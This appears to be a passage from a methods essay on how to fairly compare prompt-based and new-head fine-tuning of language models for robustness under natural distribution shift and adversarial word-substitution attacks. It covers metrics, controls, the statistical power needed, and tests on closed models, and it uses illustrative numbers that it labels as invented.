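N = A_prompt(OOD, original) − A_head(OOD, original)

K = A_prompt(ID, attacked) − A_head(ID, attacked)

D = N − K

The invented results below show two possible outcomes for the prompted model.

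| Test text | New head | Prompts, outcome 1 | Prompts, outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID, original | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| OOD, original | 80 | 84 | 84 |
| ID, attacked | 48 | 44 | 52 |
| OOD, attacked | 36 | 36 | 44 |

N is +4 in both outcomes. In outcome 1, K is −4 and D is +8, because prompts help under natural shift but hurt under attack. Nookala and colleagues describe this pattern for plain prompt-based fine-tuning. In outcome 2, K is +4 and D is 0, because prompts help equally in both cases. D would also be 0 if prompts hurt equally in both cases, so researchers need to report N and K as well.

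The fourth cell, attacked OOD text, shows whether the two effects add up. They do in outcome 2, where prompts gain 4 points from each effect and lead by 8 points in this cell. A much smaller lead would mean that the benefits overlap, perhaps because both come from avoiding the same shortcuts.

Raman and colleagues' SST-2 results give a rough estimate of D. After training on SST-2, prompts led by an average of 2.1 points across the four other sentiment datasets, and by 6.0 points under the four attacks, so D is about −4. Measured in points, prompts helped more against attacks, the reverse of outcome 1. However, the two tests used different numbers of training examples, and the result depends on the scale. Prompts raised the odds of a correct answer by 21% on natural shift and 28% under attack, which is much closer to equal. A gain of 2 points is harder to achieve near 90% accuracy than near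 50%, so D should be calculated in both points and log-odds.

### Controls

Models rarely have exactly the same ID accuracy, so researchers can interpolate between training sizes, as Liu and colleagues did. Suppose a prompted model trained on 64 examples scores 88% on film reviews and 82% on product reviews. The new-head model scores 86% and 78% with 256 examples, and 90% and 82% with 1,024. Halfway between those results, it would score 88% and 80%, so N is 2 points.

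Comparing both methods at 64 examples would answer a different question. Raman and colleagues found that, with only 60 news articles, a model with a new head struggled to learn the task, while a prompted model did very well. This result is useful to a developer with 60 examples, but we can learn little from it about robustness beyond general skill. Both comparisons are worth reporting. Zero-shot prompting has only one ID score for each template, so other methods can be compared with it at equal ID performance only if their curves pass through that score.

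Researchers should run each attack from scratch on every model, with the same allowed changes and the same query limit. A model counts as having survived if the search runs out of queries, so a low limit could make a model look robust only because attacking it takes more queries. Researchers can check for this by raising the limit until the ranking stops changing. One altered review should count as one query even if it is put through four templates. In the main comparison, the attacker may change only the review, because a model with a head has no solved examples to alter.

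A swap test can reveal whether a static attack set favours one method. The researchers save the altered reviews from each attack and give them to the other model. With invented numbers, the accuracies might be:

| Attack designed against | New head | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| New head | 48 | 70 |
| Prompts | 72 | 52 |

When each model faces attacks aimed at it, prompted models lead by 4 points. A static set made from the first row would show them 22 points ahead, and one made from the second row would show them 20 points behind. AdvGLUE could favour prompted models in this way, since its stand-in models all had standard fine-tuning. However, Wang and colleagues found that its examples also work against other models. ELECTRA, which was not a stand-in, scored 41.7% on AdvGLUE, below RoBERTa's 50.2%. But ELECTRA also had standard fine-tuning, so its score doesn't show how well the examples transfer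 to prompted models.

People also need to relabel a sample of the successful attacks on every model, without knowing which model each attack targeted. Suppose attacks flip 42% of the new-head model's answers and 38% of the prompted model's. If annotators reject 25% of the first group and 40% of the second as ambiguous or wrongly labelled, valid attacks flip 31.5% and 22.8%, and the prompted model's lead grows from 4 to 8.7 percentage points. Some labels remain doubtful even after careful filtering. On the filtered AdvGLUE examples, a single annotator agreed with the majority only 85 to 92% of the time, depending on the task, so 100% is not a realistic target.

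The rule for choosing checkpoints matters for both kinds of robustness. In the image experiments by Li and colleagues, accuracy under attack peaked early in training and then fell by more than half, so stopping at a different step could reverse a ranking of methods. The simplest fair rule is to choose every checkpoint and prompt by in-distribution accuracy alone.

Another fair rule is to give every procedure the same small OOD sample. In three training runs, Mosbach and colleagues needed only 50 examples to choose good checkpoints. This worked because accuracy varied so widely during training. A score on 50 examples has a standard error of about 7 points, which is small enough to separate a checkpoint at 50% from one at 80%, but not one at 70% from one at 74%. In-context learning could use the same 50 examples to choose a template. The final test must exclude them.

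Finally, the test reviews should date from after the model's release, which is safer than relying on its stated training cutoff. Researchers would collect and label new ID and OOD reviews and run the attacks on them. Running the same tests on old public reviews would show how much each procedure gains from text the model may have seen.

### How many examples and runs are needed

If a model has accuracy p on n test examples, the standard error of its score is:

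√(p(1 − p) / n)

The true accuracy usually lies within about two standard errors of the measured one, and the standard error shrinks as the test set grows. The size of the test set is unclear in the study by Nookala and colleagues.

Their tables label the AdvGLUE scores as test-set results. The full-data fine-tuning row matches the test scores that Wang and colleagues had published for ALBERT, but the few-shot rows probably come from the much smaller development set. The AdvGLUE team released the test set only in January 2024, and before then researchers had to submit a model to have it scored.

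| AdvGLUE task | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 148 | 1,420 |
| QQP | 78 | 422 |
| MNLI, both parts | 283 | 1,864 |
| RTE | 81 | 304 |
| QNLI | 148 | 968 |
| Total | 738 | 4,978 |

The development set sizes come from *adv glue*, TensorFlow's catalogue entry for the dataset. All 12 accuracies for LM-BFF and few-shot standard fine-tuning could be averages of five runs on the development set. On RTE, for example, 53.3% is 216 correct answers out of 405, or five runs of 81 examples. If the scores came from elsewhere, all 12 would fit by chance about 0.2% of the time.

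PET's six accuracies are consistent with averages of four results on the development set, but not of five. Its scores may therefore be averages over its four models, one for each template, although Nookala and colleagues say they evaluated the models in combination. If the scores are such averages, they would not show that combining templates improves robustness.

The main claim against LM-BFF rests on an average relative drop 1.6 points larger than that of full-data fine-tuning. On the development set, LM-BFF's average accuracy under attack has a standard error of about 1.9 points, or 2.3 points of relative drop after dividing by its GLUE accuracy of 81.4%. With the error in the full-data score and the variation between LM-BFF's runs included, the 95% margin on the 1.6-point difference is roughly 5 points either way. LM-BFF could therefore be somewhat more robust than full-data fine-tuning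 or considerably less robust. Even if every score came from the test set, the margin would be at least 2.5 points, which is still larger than the difference.

Some differences on single tasks are large enough to detect. Under attack on SST-2, LM-BFF scored 54.1% and full-data fine-tuning scored 66.8%. The standard error of that 12.7-point difference is about 4.3 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

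Researchers would need about 15,300 test examples for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.6 points when accuracy is near 50%. Testing both models on the same examples lowers the number, because only examples that exactly one model gets right affect the measured difference. If those make up 20% of the set, about 6,100 examples are enough.

Using more test examples does not reduce the variation from training samples and prompts. Microsoft's *You get what you measure*, which introduces a few-shot benchmark, reports wide variation between runs of standard fine-tuning, especially in larger models, and considerable variation with prompt-based fine-tuning. It recommends using several training samples and reporting the mean and variance. In the study by Nookala and colleagues, the standard deviation of LM-BFF's accuracy under attack between runs ranged from 0.9 to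 6.4 points, depending on the task.

For D, the two sources of error combine approximately as follows:

SE(D)² = (q_N + q_K) / n + 2(s_N² + s_K²) / r

Here q is the share of test examples that exactly one of the two models gets right, s is the standard deviation between runs, and r is the number of runs. The subscripts N and K refer to natural shift and attack. If each run uses a new training sample and a new template, s includes the variation from both. Researchers can separate the two by testing every sample with every template, as Mosbach and colleagues did for in-context learning with ten samples and three templates.

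The next table assumes that q is 10% for natural shift and 25% for attacks, and that s is 2 and 4 points.

| Test examples per cell | Runs per procedure | Smallest D detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5 | 8.7 points |
| 2,000 | 10 | 6.7 points |
| 20,000 | 10 | 5.7 points |
| 2,000 | 40 | 4.6 points |
| 5,000 | 100 | 2.9 points |

With 10 runs, a test set ten times larger improves the result by only 1 point, while increasing the runs to 40 improves it by 2. Giving both procedures the same training samples should help further, since an unlucky sample will often hurt both. Attacks are slow, so a practical plan would be to run the whole design on unaltered text and attack the models at only two or three training sizes.

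### Models available only through an interface

Many of the strongest current models are available only through a company's interface. Outside researchers cannot add a random head to such a model or choose which weights to train, so they cannot test the effects of either. They can still test whether exposure to examples from one source does harm by comparing in-context learning with zero-shot prompting and varying the number of examples. If they compared the closed model with a smaller fine-tuned one, the two would again differ in size as well as method.

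Attacks also become harder to compare. TextFooler needs the model's confidence scores to find important words, but an interface may return only a written answer. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes attacks on zero-shot classifiers that return only text, which a program then converts into a label. Without confidence scores, an attacker learns only whether the answer changed, so the search is weaker and the model can look more robust than it is. To compare models fairly, researchers would have to hide the open models' confidence scores too.

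Experiments on closed models should also record the exact model version and repeat some queries, since the same input can get different answers. An answer that changes when the same text is resubmitted should not count as a successful attack. The results could then be compared with those from the full design on the largest open models. If in-context learning and zero-shot prompting show the same pattern in both, the findings on open models are more likely to apply to closed ones.

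### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the result each explanation predicts if it is the only one that applies. The first results column compares procedures at the same number of examples, and the other columns compare them at the same ID accuracy.

| Explanation | ID, original | OOD, original | ID, attacked | OOD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random head | New head behind when examples are few | New head behind; fitting it first closes the gap | New head behind; fitting it first closes the gap | The same, probably with a larger gap |
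| Match to pretraining | Prompts ahead when examples are few | Prompts ahead even of a head fitted first | Prompts ahead even of a head fitted first | Prompts ahead even of a head fitted first |
| Less exposure to ID data | Trained models ahead when examples are many | In-context learning and zero-shot prompting ahead, more so as the others train on more data | The same, but only if training teaches cues that an attacker can change | Lead at least from the natural shift |
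| Model size | Larger models ahead; procedures level within a size | Larger models ahead; procedures level within a size | Larger models ahead; procedures level within a size | Larger models ahead; procedures level within a size |
| Contamination | Scores higher on old reviews than on new ones | Prompts ahead on old reviews only | Prompts ahead on old reviews only, if memorised answers survive the changes | As under attack on ID text |
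| Averaging over prompts | Little difference | Some gain, but only with several templates | Larger gain, but only with several templates | Gain, but only with several templates |

Several of these causes probably act together, so comparisons between procedures matter more than any single score. If training the new classification head before the rest of the model removes the gap on out-of-distribution reviews but not on adversarial inputs, then the head's random initialization explains only prompting's advantage under natural shift. If averaging several new-head models brings the same gain as averaging several templates, then the gain comes from averaging rather than from prompting.

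The explanations also predict different values of D. Less exposure to ID data should make D positive if attackers don't exploit the habits a model learns from one source. Averaging should make D negative because it should help more under attack. A random head or a match with pretraining could affect both kinds of robustness about equally, leaving D near zero.
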